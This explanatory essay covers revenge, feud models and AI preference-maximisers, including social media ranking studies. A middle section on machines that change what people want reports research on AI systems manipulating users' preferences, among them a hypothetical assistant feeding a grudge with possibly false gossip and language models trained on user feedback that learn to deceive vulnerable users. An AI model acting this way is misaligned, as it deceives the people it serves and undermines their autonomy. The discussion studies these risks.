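Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model explains how two peaceful groups can end up fighting, and why they stop. The groups take turns, and a new person acts each time. That person sees only how the last act appeared, then chooses a friendly or hostile act. Ordinary people want to match the other side, and do best when both are friendly. But a friendly act looks hostile with probability π, while a hostile act never looks friendly. The other group may also, with probability μ₀, consist of aggressors who attack whatever happens.

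Someone who sees a hostile act on turn t has to judge whether he is facing aggressors or the result of an earlier mistake. As long as everyone before him has answered hostility with hostility, a single misreading at any point would have been enough to start the fighting. The probability that the others are aggressors is therefore

μₜ = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ))

where (1 − π)ᵗ is the chance that nobody has misread anything in t turns.

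Suppose people start out believing there is a 10% chance that the other group is aggressive (μ₀), and a peaceful act has a 5% chance of being misread as an attack (π). Suppose also that people will risk a friendly act only if they put the chance of facing aggressors below 25%. An apparent attack on turn 1 raises that chance to 69%, so the victim fights back. The next person cannot tell a reply from an attack, and fights too. By turn 4 there have been more opportunities for a mistake to have started the fighting, so the chance of facing aggressors is down to 37%. On turn 8 it drops just below 25%. Somebody then tries a friendly act, and if the other group is peaceful, the fighting stops until the next misreading.

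Conflicts in the model last longer when fighting does less harm to both sides, when they benefit less from peace, and when they are more suspicious to begin with. Making misreadings rarer may not help. If they almost never happen, people take an apparent attack very seriously, so although fewer conflicts start, each one takes much longer to end. A conflict would end at once if one side learned that it had started the fighting, because it would no longer see the other's hostility as a sign of aggression. If the Marrens found out about the slug pellets, they could see Osler's letter to the council as a reply to their own.

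The result depends on people knowing little about the past. Acemoglu and Wolitzky contrast their model with one by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti in which information accumulates and the groups settle into either permanent war or permanent peace. In a later chapter, *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2025), Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation and private ones to lasting conflict. That is discouraging for feuds like the Marrens', where one family may never hear about the other's mistaken belief.

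The people in the 2014 model don't hold grudges, either. They fight out of caution and stop when they think the other side is probably harmless. The model fits the Marrens and the Oslers, whose quarrel rests on an error, better than it fits Tarn. He already knows what Venner did, and Venner's thriving garage would offend him even if he thought Venner was harmless.

### Keeping the peace without a state

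Revenge doesn't always lead to more revenge, even in societies without police or courts. The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued that the threat of a feud could help keep order in these societies because people had ties on both sides of most quarrels. If a woman's cousin kills her husband's brother, the husband has relatives who want vengeance and in-laws who want a settlement, and he has to go on living among both. A Times Higher Education review of Gluckman's *Custom and Conflict in Africa* gives the example of enemies who have to cooperate in rain ceremonies during a drought.

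Gluckman based his argument partly on studies of the Nuer, cattle-herders in what is now South Sudan. Evans-Pritchard (1940), in *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, describes villagers who ate at one another's homesteads so freely that their food was almost a common stock. Feuding with neighbours could therefore mean losing a source of food. The argument is weaker for more distant enemies. In Okamura and Glickman's exchange, *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Okamura stresses that Gluckman expected divided loyalties to contain disputes mainly at the most local level.

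The experiments partly support Gluckman, since players who feared a feud usually avoided one. But in Nikiforakis's games the same fear protected free riders, so such peace may mean only that nobody dares to confront a wrongdoer. It can also fail when the balance of strength changes. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* suggests that the deterrent effect of aggression depends on whether the weaker party can become more dangerous, and cites homicides in which someone who was losing an argument went to get a weapon.

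When deterrence failed, people could still end a feud before it exhausted them. Among the Nuer, the dead man's family could accept cattle in place of a life. The cattle could pay for a marriage in his name, and the children of that marriage counted as his, so the payment partly made up for his death. A mediator known as the leopard-skin chief sheltered the killer and negotiated the payment, but could not impose it. Larger conflicts have ended in a similar way. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to share power in 1957, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that some of the most hard-line leaders, including the Conservative Laureano Gómez, led the effort.

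Courts take punishment out of the victim's hands, which changes how the offender sees it. *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Muñoz and Nikiforakis, 2023) found that offenders were 66% more likely to retaliate when the victim punished them than when an uninvolved third party imposed the same penalty. Survey respondents were also more inclined to suspect ulterior motives when the victim did the punishing. But *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014) found that many people will take revenge on third parties too, and that the threat of revenge makes third parties much less willing to punish.

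### Brakes that need revenge to be difficult

Fear of retaliation deters revenge only if the avenger risks retaliation, which usually requires that the victim can tell whom to blame. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, students destroyed far more of their partners' money when the partners couldn't tell whether the loss was due to chance. An avenger also has much less to fear if he can find a penalty that his enemy has no means of returning.

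Cooling-off periods can only work if revenge takes time. Bolle's players became less aggressive when they had to wait, and Ruth Marren kept her letter for three weeks before it went in. If she had been able to send it in the first hour, she would not have had those three weeks to change her mind.

Other restraints on revenge depend on what people would lose by fighting. A man with divided loyalties holds back because a feud would lose him food, in-laws and help with the herd, and he may be less restrained if he can pursue it without his neighbours finding out. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, too, conflict lasts longer when people lose less by it, because they have less reason to gamble on peace. Charging people directly for destruction seems to matter less, since it reduced destruction only modestly in the games that Karakostas and colleagues reviewed.

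Whether a family accepts compensation depends partly on how difficult revenge would be. They are more likely to accept cattle if killing the murderer would be dangerous. But compensation and an admission of guilt also give them something they may want more than a death. If Ruth Marren believed evidence that the original wrong never happened, she would have nothing left to avenge, however easy revenge had become.

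Courts reduce feuds partly because the state makes private violence risky, and partly because a neutral judge provokes less resentment than an enemy does. But people who take revenge lawfully avoid that risk, and can have a neutral official's authority behind them. The Marrens complained to the licensing office and the Oslers to the council. The officials were as neutral as Muñoz and Nikiforakis's third parties, but each family knew who had written the letter.

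## What an AI that maximises stated preferences does in a feud

Much of what restrains revenge does so by making it expensive, slow or dangerous. An AI that helps people get what they want tends to make things cheap, quick and safe, and revenge need not be an exception. How far this goes depends on whose wants the AI counts, and over what period. Three designs behave quite differently in a feud:

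- A request-granter serves whoever is using it. If Ruth Marren asks for a letter to the licensing office, it writes one, and Paul Osler's loss matters only as far as she cares about it.
- A present-sum maximiser adds up how much everybody affected would gain or lose from an act, Paul included, and chooses the act with the highest total. It ignores what people will do or want afterwards.
- A long-run maximiser adds up everybody's satisfaction over a long period, including their satisfaction with whatever the act leads to.

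An ordinary chatbot is closest to the request-granter, although its training may make it refuse the worst requests. The summing designs are mostly theoretical. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from behaviour. Russell lists the preferences of evil people among the problems his proposal leaves open.

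The uncertainty does some good. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a robot that could book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. If it asks first, she can turn down a room she would dislike, and the expected value rises to +18 if every figure in the range is equally likely. An assistant built this way would check with Ruth before sending her letter, which matters because she hesitated for three weeks. It would not help Paul, because once Ruth says yes, an assistant that only grants requests has no doubt left to resolve.

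### Cheaper, quicker and safer revenge

People buy more punishment when it costs less. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) had 216 students play a group-project game in threes. No two players met more than once, so punishing someone could not earn the punisher better treatment later. The price of taking a dollar from another player varied at random, from nothing to $1.20.

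| Price of removing one dollar | Average number of dollars removed from each other player |
|---|---|
| Free | Just over 3 |
| 5 cents | 1.95 |
| 10 cents | 1.62 |
| 60 cents | 0.49 |
| $1.20 | 0.38 |

About a quarter of the students never punished anybody. Even when punishment was free, the others aimed it mainly at people who had contributed little, so lowering the price mostly increased the harm done to apparent wrongdoers. Price had a much stronger effect here than in the review by Karakostas and colleagues, but the players in that review usually had nothing to resent, and the review measured how often people destroyed money, not how much. The students in Anderson and Putterman's game were spending small sums of experimental money, which is different from spending an afternoon filling in forms. Still, if an assistant reduces that afternoon to a minute, somebody who would have sent one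 complaint could plausibly send four.

A request-granter also shortens the delay. An assistant with access to Ruth's email could have sent her letter within the hour. The summing designs don't have to wait for a request. They can act on wants that people stated in a survey months ago, some of which they may no longer have.

The effect on risk is harder to judge. An assistant may find a penalty that the enemy cannot return. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) predicts that conflict will grow faster and larger as people delegate tasks to AI agents, because agents may overcome technical, legal and social constraints on opportunism, but it concerns markets and copyright and does not measure feuds. But the enemy will have an assistant too. In *Trilemma* (2026), personal agents plan a team's work on behalf of four employees whose private wishes cannot all be met. If the Marrens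 and the Oslers each had an agent like that, either family could retaliate almost at once. Fear of retaliation prevented most feuds in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiments, so the two families might leave each other alone if both understood how quickly the other could retaliate.

With a summing design, the machine itself carries out the revenge, so the avenger does not risk bungling it. The avenger may also be able to work out in advance whether the machine will help the victims strike back. The machine will not help them if there are too few of them for their revenge to raise the total.

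### When a killing passes the test

Killing makes the arithmetic simple, because the dead drop out of later calculations. If the only alternative is to do nothing, a present-sum maximiser approves a killing when

n·g > L + m·c

where n is the number of avengers, g is what each of them gains, L is what the target loses, m is the number of surviving relatives and c is what each relative loses.

Suppose two families of ten, the Dunmores and the Kells, have an old quarrel. Each avenger gains 3 from a killing, the target loses 15, and each surviving relative loses 1. The families take turns, beginning with the Dunmores. Each killing avenges the one before it, so the feud stops if the machine refuses a request, because the other family has already had its revenge.

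| Killing | Avengers | Their gain | Target's loss | Relatives' loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A Kell dies | 10 | 30 | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| 2. A Dunmore dies | 9 | 27 | 15 | 9 | +3 |
| 3. A Kell dies | 9 | 27 | 15 | 8 | +4 |
| 4. A Dunmore dies | 8 | 24 | 15 | 8 | +1 |
| 5. A Kell dies | 8 | 24 | 15 | 7 | +2 |
| 6. A Dunmore would die | 7 | 21 | 15 | 7 | −1 |

The machine approves five killings and refuses the sixth. After the five deaths, the recorded total is +16, because the 15 survivors have gained 77 between them and the dead have lost 61. A survivor loses 1 when a relative is killed and gains 3 when the death is avenged, so the machine counts the rest of the family as better off after a murder and revenge than if there had been no murder.

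A request-granter does not apply the test and helps whichever family is asking, since the people asking always gain. It continues until the last Kell is dead. By then 19 people have died, one Dunmore is left, and the total is −75. In this example, adding up everybody's wants saves 14 lives compared with granting every request.

The result depends on how much the families say they mind losing a relative. If each relative loses 2 instead of 1, the first killing scores 30 − 15 − 18 = −3, so the machine refuses it and nobody dies.

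Harsanyi's method of measuring wants by the risks people will take could value a life at only five times one avenger's satisfaction, absurd as that may seem. If a Dunmore would accept a one-in-five chance of being killed in return for certain revenge, the revenge is worth at least a fifth of his life to him. Few people would accept such a risk, and if the avengers were about as willing to take risks as most people, the machine would refuse. If L were 100, for instance, each of the ten avengers would have to gain more than 10.9.

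But more avengers can make up for weaker feelings. With the original losses, a thousand avengers would each need to gain only a little over 0.024. The test also gives less protection to people with few relatives. Nine avengers are needed to justify killing somebody with nine relatives, but six are enough if the target has none. A lone avenger would have to gain more than the target loses. A present-sum maximiser would therefore refuse most private revenge, and would most endanger isolated people whom many others dislike.

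People could also exploit the test by exaggerating. A Kell who wanted the sixth killing to go ahead could say that revenge was worth 10 to him, which would raise the killing's score from −1 to +6. The Dunmores could exaggerate their grief in the same way. Even honest answers may not reflect people's welfare, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. The survivors might feel no better than Carlsmith's students did after punishing the free rider.

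The example also assumes that people want to avenge a particular death. If the Dunmores acted from spite, and gained 3 from the death of any Kell, the machine's refusal of the sixth killing would not end the killing. The next Dunmore request would score +3, because eight Dunmores would gain and only six Kells would be left to grieve. Each later Dunmore request would score higher. The Kells would be too few to get their own requests approved, and the machine would help to kill all of them.

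### When people retaliate without help

A long-run maximiser would approve the same five killings, since each adds to the total. It differs from a present-sum maximiser when one side will retaliate with or without help.

Suppose there are ten Dunmores and five Kells, with the original values. The Dunmores will kill only with the machine's help, but the Kells will kill without it. The first killing scores 30 − 15 − 4 = +11, so a present-sum maximiser approves it. The four remaining Kells then kill a Dunmore on their own, which scores −12. When the Dunmores ask again, the next killing also scores above zero, so the machine approves it. If this continues until the last Kell is dead, nine people have died and the scores add up to −25.

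A long-run maximiser that foresaw this would refuse the first request. It would avoid the AI's mistake on the weaker reading of step 5, which is failing to account for long-term effects. But the Kells might still be unsafe. If the machine could prevent them from retaliating, it would do better to approve the first killing, gain the +11 and protect the Dunmores afterwards.

### Whether a capable maximiser would make peace

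One objection is that a competent AI would end the feud, because peace is usually worth far more to people than revenge, and a system that was good at satisfying preferences would detect this.

Suppose somebody offers the Dunmores and the Kells a settlement before the first killing. The settlement is worth 2 to each of the 20 people, or +40 in all, and the offer lapses if anybody dies. Both summing designs choose the settlement, because the first killing scores only +6 and the whole feud only +16. The request-granter does not, because the Dunmores have asked for a killing and nobody has asked for a settlement. It would help with a settlement if both families asked for one.

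The objection is right about the summing designs if people's stated wants favour peace strongly enough. In most real feuds they probably would, because feuding families suffer much that a loss of 1 for each relative leaves out, including the fear of being next. But the machine gives peace no weight of its own, and small changes to the example change its choice.

- If the settlement is worth only 0.5 to each person, it scores +10. A present-sum maximiser still chooses it over a killing at +6. A long-run maximiser prefers the feud, at +16.
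- If the offer stays open, a long-run maximiser does best to let three people die first, for +13, and then settle with the remaining 17, for +34. That makes +47, compared with +40 for settling at once.
- If the Dunmores are spiteful, helping them to kill all ten Kells without a reply scores +105.

In all three cases, the machine that looks further ahead chooses more deaths than the one that looks only at the present, although it chooses fewer with unequal families. Looking ahead helps the machine get a higher total, and whether that means peace depends on what the total includes.

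People in a feud may also understate how much they want peace. A family that admits it would welcome a settlement weakens its bargaining position, and angry people may not know how much they would value one. In the trials that McGaughey and colleagues report, meeting the offender reduced victims' wish for violent revenge. A machine that relied on what victims said beforehand would therefore have undervalued arranging the meeting.

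Step 4 of the argument is therefore conditional. A request-granter prolongs a feud if cost, delay or fear would otherwise have stopped it. A summing machine does so only if people also say they value revenge highly enough and peace little enough. In the original example, five people die who would have lived if the Dunmores had been too frightened to start.

### Machines that change what people want

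The calculations so far treat each person's wants as fixed, but an AI can change what people want. A long-run maximiser can therefore raise its score either by giving people what they want or by leading them to want things that are easier to provide.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when an AI can score higher by changing what a person wants. In the standard mathematical model, one fixed function scores everything the AI does. The paper instead lets the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In its example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see any, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if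 it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the AI cannot undo a change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoided it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The gain in satisfaction keeps accumulating, so it eventually outweighs the one-time loss from changing the person's mind.

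In a feud, the AI could gain by dissolving a grudge or by cultivating it. Suppose an assistant could treat Joseph Tarn in three ways. If it leaves his grudge alone, he scores 1 a month. If it feeds the grudge with regular news of Venner's troubles, he would be upset at first, scoring −1 for a month, and then pleased, scoring 3 a month. If it tries to reconcile him to what happened, he would hate that for six months, scoring −2 a month, and then be content, scoring 4 a month.

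| Planning period | Leave the grudge alone | Cultivate it | Dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| 36 months | 36 | 104 | 108 |

Over periods of more than 32 months, the assistant does best by dissolving the grudge. Over shorter periods of at least three months, it does best by cultivating the grudge. But if a reconciled Tarn scored 2.5 a month instead of 4, cultivating the grudge would be best over any period of at least three months, however long.

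These figures leave out Venner's losses. A machine that counted them would look for a grudge that pleased Tarn greatly and harmed Venner little. A steady supply of gossip might be enough. If the machine measures success by what Tarn tells it, the gossip need not be true, because Tarn will report the same satisfaction as long as he believes Venner's garage is failing. The feud could then go on for years and harm hardly anyone, which a defender of the machine might count as a success. But Tarn would still be deceived, and preoccupied with a man he might otherwise have forgotten.

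Some evidence suggests that training can produce manipulation of this kind. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment did not involve real people or revenge, but someone with a fresh grudge could well be among the vulnerable.

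Judging success by behaviour has a similar problem. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that recommends videos to people who have both real preferences and irrational weaknesses. When the system had information about both and chose the videos each person was most likely to finish, people finished 77% of them but would on average have been better off doing something else. When it chose the videos each person would most enjoy, people finished 46% and were better off for watching. Gorman and Armstrong built the weaknesses into the model, so the simulation shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. If brooding works like one of those weaknesses, a system that learned from Tarn's behaviour could score higher by keeping him brooding.

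### Why serving present or past wants is no cure

A present-sum maximiser, which takes no account of future wants, has no reason to cultivate a grudge for later use, but it can still create one by accident. When it approves the first killing, nine Kells start to want revenge, and on the next turn it counts that want in full. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with clickbait. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, because it ignores the fact that the user will lose trust in its recommendations. Planning further ahead would correct that mistake, but it also makes slower kinds of manipulation possible and gives them more time to succeed.

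Another option is for the system to keep serving the wants people had when they first used it. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system could still have an incentive to influence what people want. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest it would convert him again. Similarly, if an assistant learned Tarn's wants in the week of his brother's funeral and he began to soften years later, it would try to restore the grudge. Asking him from time to time what he wants might not help, since a man whose grudge the assistant has sustained will say that he still has it.

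An assistant may have this effect merely by remembering. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants build up a picture of their values from past behaviour and draw them back towards it. As circumstances change, people's values lag behind the values that would now suit them best. When conditions change at a steady speed v, the lag settles at

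lag = v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how readily people learn from their own experience. With no pull from the assistant, the lag is v/w. With the default values in their simulations (α and λ both 0.1, and w 0.05), the formula gives a lag of 40v instead of 20v, so the assistant doubles it. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24v.

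They also simulated a sudden, extreme change. People whose assistants had a weak influence soon adapted, but those whose assistants had a strong influence remained very poorly adapted and kept using them heavily, because person and assistant still agreed. If Ruth Marren learned about the slug pellets after a year of complaining to her assistant about Paul, she could be in a similar position, since everything the assistant remembered about her would come from the time when she thought he was guilty. However, Tomašev and colleagues assume, without testing this on real users, that assistants pull people towards their past values. An assistant that told Ruth about the slug pellets would pull her the other way.

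### Limits on how far a machine may change people

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose actions can change what people want. They conclude that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious objective allows an action only if the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might come to have. The assistant could then neither get the garage closed, because a forgiving Tarn would object, nor try to reconcile him with Venner, because the vengeful Tarn would object. It could still help him with his taxes. Such caution would be a serious defect for most purposes, but it is less serious in a feud, where many requests are harmful.

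Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that an AI cannot avoid influencing what people want, and that designers should therefore set limits on how it does so. They propose five:

- The AI should not set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should still approve of the outcome when they look back on it.
- The AI should change what the person wants only so much and so fast, compared with some baseline.
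- The AI should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the AI is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open.

The fourth limit is probably the most useful in a feud. It would rule out false news about Venner's garage. Kanwal and Tran would also allow an AI to correct factual errors when there is reliable evidence, so the assistant could tell Ruth about the slug pellets.

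The limit on the amount of change is less helpful. If the baseline is what Tarn would have wanted without the AI, and he would have kept his grudge, then weakening it counts as influence just as much as strengthening it does. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's existing preferences "encode structural harm", and they give violence as an example. Their proposal leaves designers to decide which changes are improvements. Asking for approval in hindsight does not settle this either, since Tarn might well approve after ten happy years of following Venner's misfortunes.

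Kanwal and Tran add that all this becomes harder when an AI serves many people whose preferences affect one another. In a feud, each side's grudge is partly a response to the other's. An assistant that eased Tarn's grudge but left Venner hostile might only make Tarn easier to hurt.

An AI could also ask people in advance which kinds of change to their preferences they would accept. Russell calls these views about change meta-preferences, and he told Quanta Magazine that robots could learn them. This would protect people who fear becoming bitter and would want help to avoid it. It would do less for Tarn if he saw forgiving Venner as a betrayal of his brother, because he would then refuse the change that could end the feud.

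## Social media feeds and hostility towards opponents

Social media feeds are the largest systems in use that try to give people what they want. A feed infers each user's wants from clicks, replies and time spent, so it serves revealed preferences rather than stated requests. It can act on them only by choosing which posts to show. A feed could not get Paul Osler's licence revoked, but it could give the Marrens a new reason to resent him every morning. Researchers have studied thousands of real users to test whether feeds do something like this. The opponents in these studies are usually supporters of a rival political party, and most people dislike them much less than Tarn dislikes Venner.

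### How engagement ranking works

When a user opens the app, the platform collects candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe the version that Twitter (now X) used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. In simplified form, such an algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

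score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of response, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives that kind of response. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

The choice of weights can change which post a user sees first. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose Ruth Marren's feed could show her either a cousin's holiday photos or a neighbour's post defending Osler. She has a 6% chance of liking the photos and a 0.2% chance of replying to them. She has a 1% chance of liking the neighbour's post but a 2% chance of replying, because it makes her furious. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photos score 0.06 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.11 and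 the neighbour's post scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.55, so she sees the neighbour's post first. If she replies, the platform will raise its estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts.

Hostile posts do seem to attract this kind of response. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about the opposing political side drew an especially large number of comments and reactions, above all Facebook's "angry" reaction. Facebook had announced in a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together" that it would give comments and reactions more weight.

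That finding is a correlation, and hostile posts may do well partly because they are about politics. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment on the platform Bluesky in which hardly any participants engaged with toxic or morally charged posts. Small groups appear to do most of the posting and responding, and the algorithm then shows the results to everybody else. In effect, the algorithm gives more weight to people who react often than to people who scroll past.

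### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

A feed may be angry because the algorithm favours anger or because the user follows angry people. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to distinguish these causes. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had selected for each user, hiding them from view during collection. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. This baseline reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, but no prediction of engagement.

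Users then rated the tweets from both lists in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author was expressing, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether the author was hostile to the other side, and said whether it had changed their feelings about either side.

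The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied in the chronological list.

| Rating | Difference made by the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
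| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The increase in angry political tweets is fairly large, but the change in how readers felt about their opponents is small. Readers also felt slightly happier (+0.12), as well as sadder and more anxious, when reading the algorithm's tweets. Results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the users, judged the tweets' content.

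Overall, users barely preferred the posts chosen by the algorithm to those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political posts less than the chronological feed's. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm was on. The algorithm was satisfying the preferences users revealed through their behavior while partly going against the ones they stated.

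The participants were paid volunteers who were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also has some influence on the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological list.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also worked out what users would have seen if the feed had followed their answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with the algorithm's selection, this feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and left readers happier.

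Twitter's algorithm showed users more hostility than they said they wanted. A feed that maximised their stated preferences would have been calmer, so the fault seems to lie in inferring what people want from their behaviour. This fits poorly with a simple version of the argument, in which people say they want hostile things and a machine prolongs their conflicts by supplying them.

But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. If Ruth Marren's feed worked this way, the neighbour's defence of Osler would disappear, and posts accusing him of poisoning the dog would stay. Her morning would be more pleasant, but she would be less likely to see anything that made her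 doubt his guilt.

The survey question also covered only what people wanted to read. Someone tired of angry posts may still want an enemy ruined. An assistant that ignored Ruth's clicks and went only by what she said would still write the letter to the licensing office.

It is uncertain how far stated preferences generally favour a person's own side. Milli and colleagues chose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them selected for engagement, and few of these may have been civil posts by opponents. They also cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences showed people fewer posts from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own racial or religious group. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not tilt further towards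 the reader's side, though this added a goal of the designers' own to what users had asked for.

People can also want one thing now and think they should want another. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they ideally want. The results suggest that people who would ideally read a balanced political article are more likely to choose a sensational one if shown it, and will enjoy it more, but will afterwards feel their time was less well spent and be less inclined to use the service again.

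### Replying to posts one dislikes

Epstein and colleagues looked for where people's behaviour departs from their values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, who rated the importance of basic values such as tradition, caring and security. The researchers used a language model to identify which of 19 values each post expressed, then examined which posts from accounts the users followed were promoted into the "For You" feed by X's algorithm.

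The accounts people followed broadly shared their values. The average correlation between a user's values and those expressed in the posts was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. But among these posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that fitted users' values less well, with an average correlation of −0.15. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at how users had responded to posts.

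| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more to content that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of responses, but the algorithm weights them heavily, so they could still shape what the feed shows. If a user argues with a post, the algorithm could show them more posts like it, and they may argue with those too.

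Epstein and colleagues have not tested that loop directly, and their evidence for it is thin. The data include 961 responses by 149 users, so the figures for replies may rest on only about 65 of them. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study show the opposite.

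A post can also conflict with someone's values without being hostile. X most promoted the values of security, tradition and obeying rules, and it demoted caring and dependability. Engagement ranking also doesn't always favour the other side. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found that Twitter made posts by far-left friends about 22% more visible to far-left participants, although the study had only 51 such participants.

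Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports the explanation based on replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger. He said that X then gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, a platform can make its feed far less provocative by changing one weight, while still ranking by engagement.

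Another approach is to let users choose how much each value counts in ranking their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls for doing this. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' own values and differed substantially from their usual feeds. Epstein warned in his interview with 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". Milli's feed based on stated preferences had much the same drawback.

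### Whether hostile feeds make people more hostile

Seeing many hostile posts does not necessarily make people more hostile. To test whether it does, Piccardi and colleagues changed what people saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans, completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile, and before the intervention they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

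The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days and then altered some of them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with participants' politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

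Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group at the end, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in animosity between American parties. Both changes are still small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it did not measure whether the changes lasted. Anger while scrolling rose or fell by about five points out of 100, but the final survey found no significant effect on emotions.

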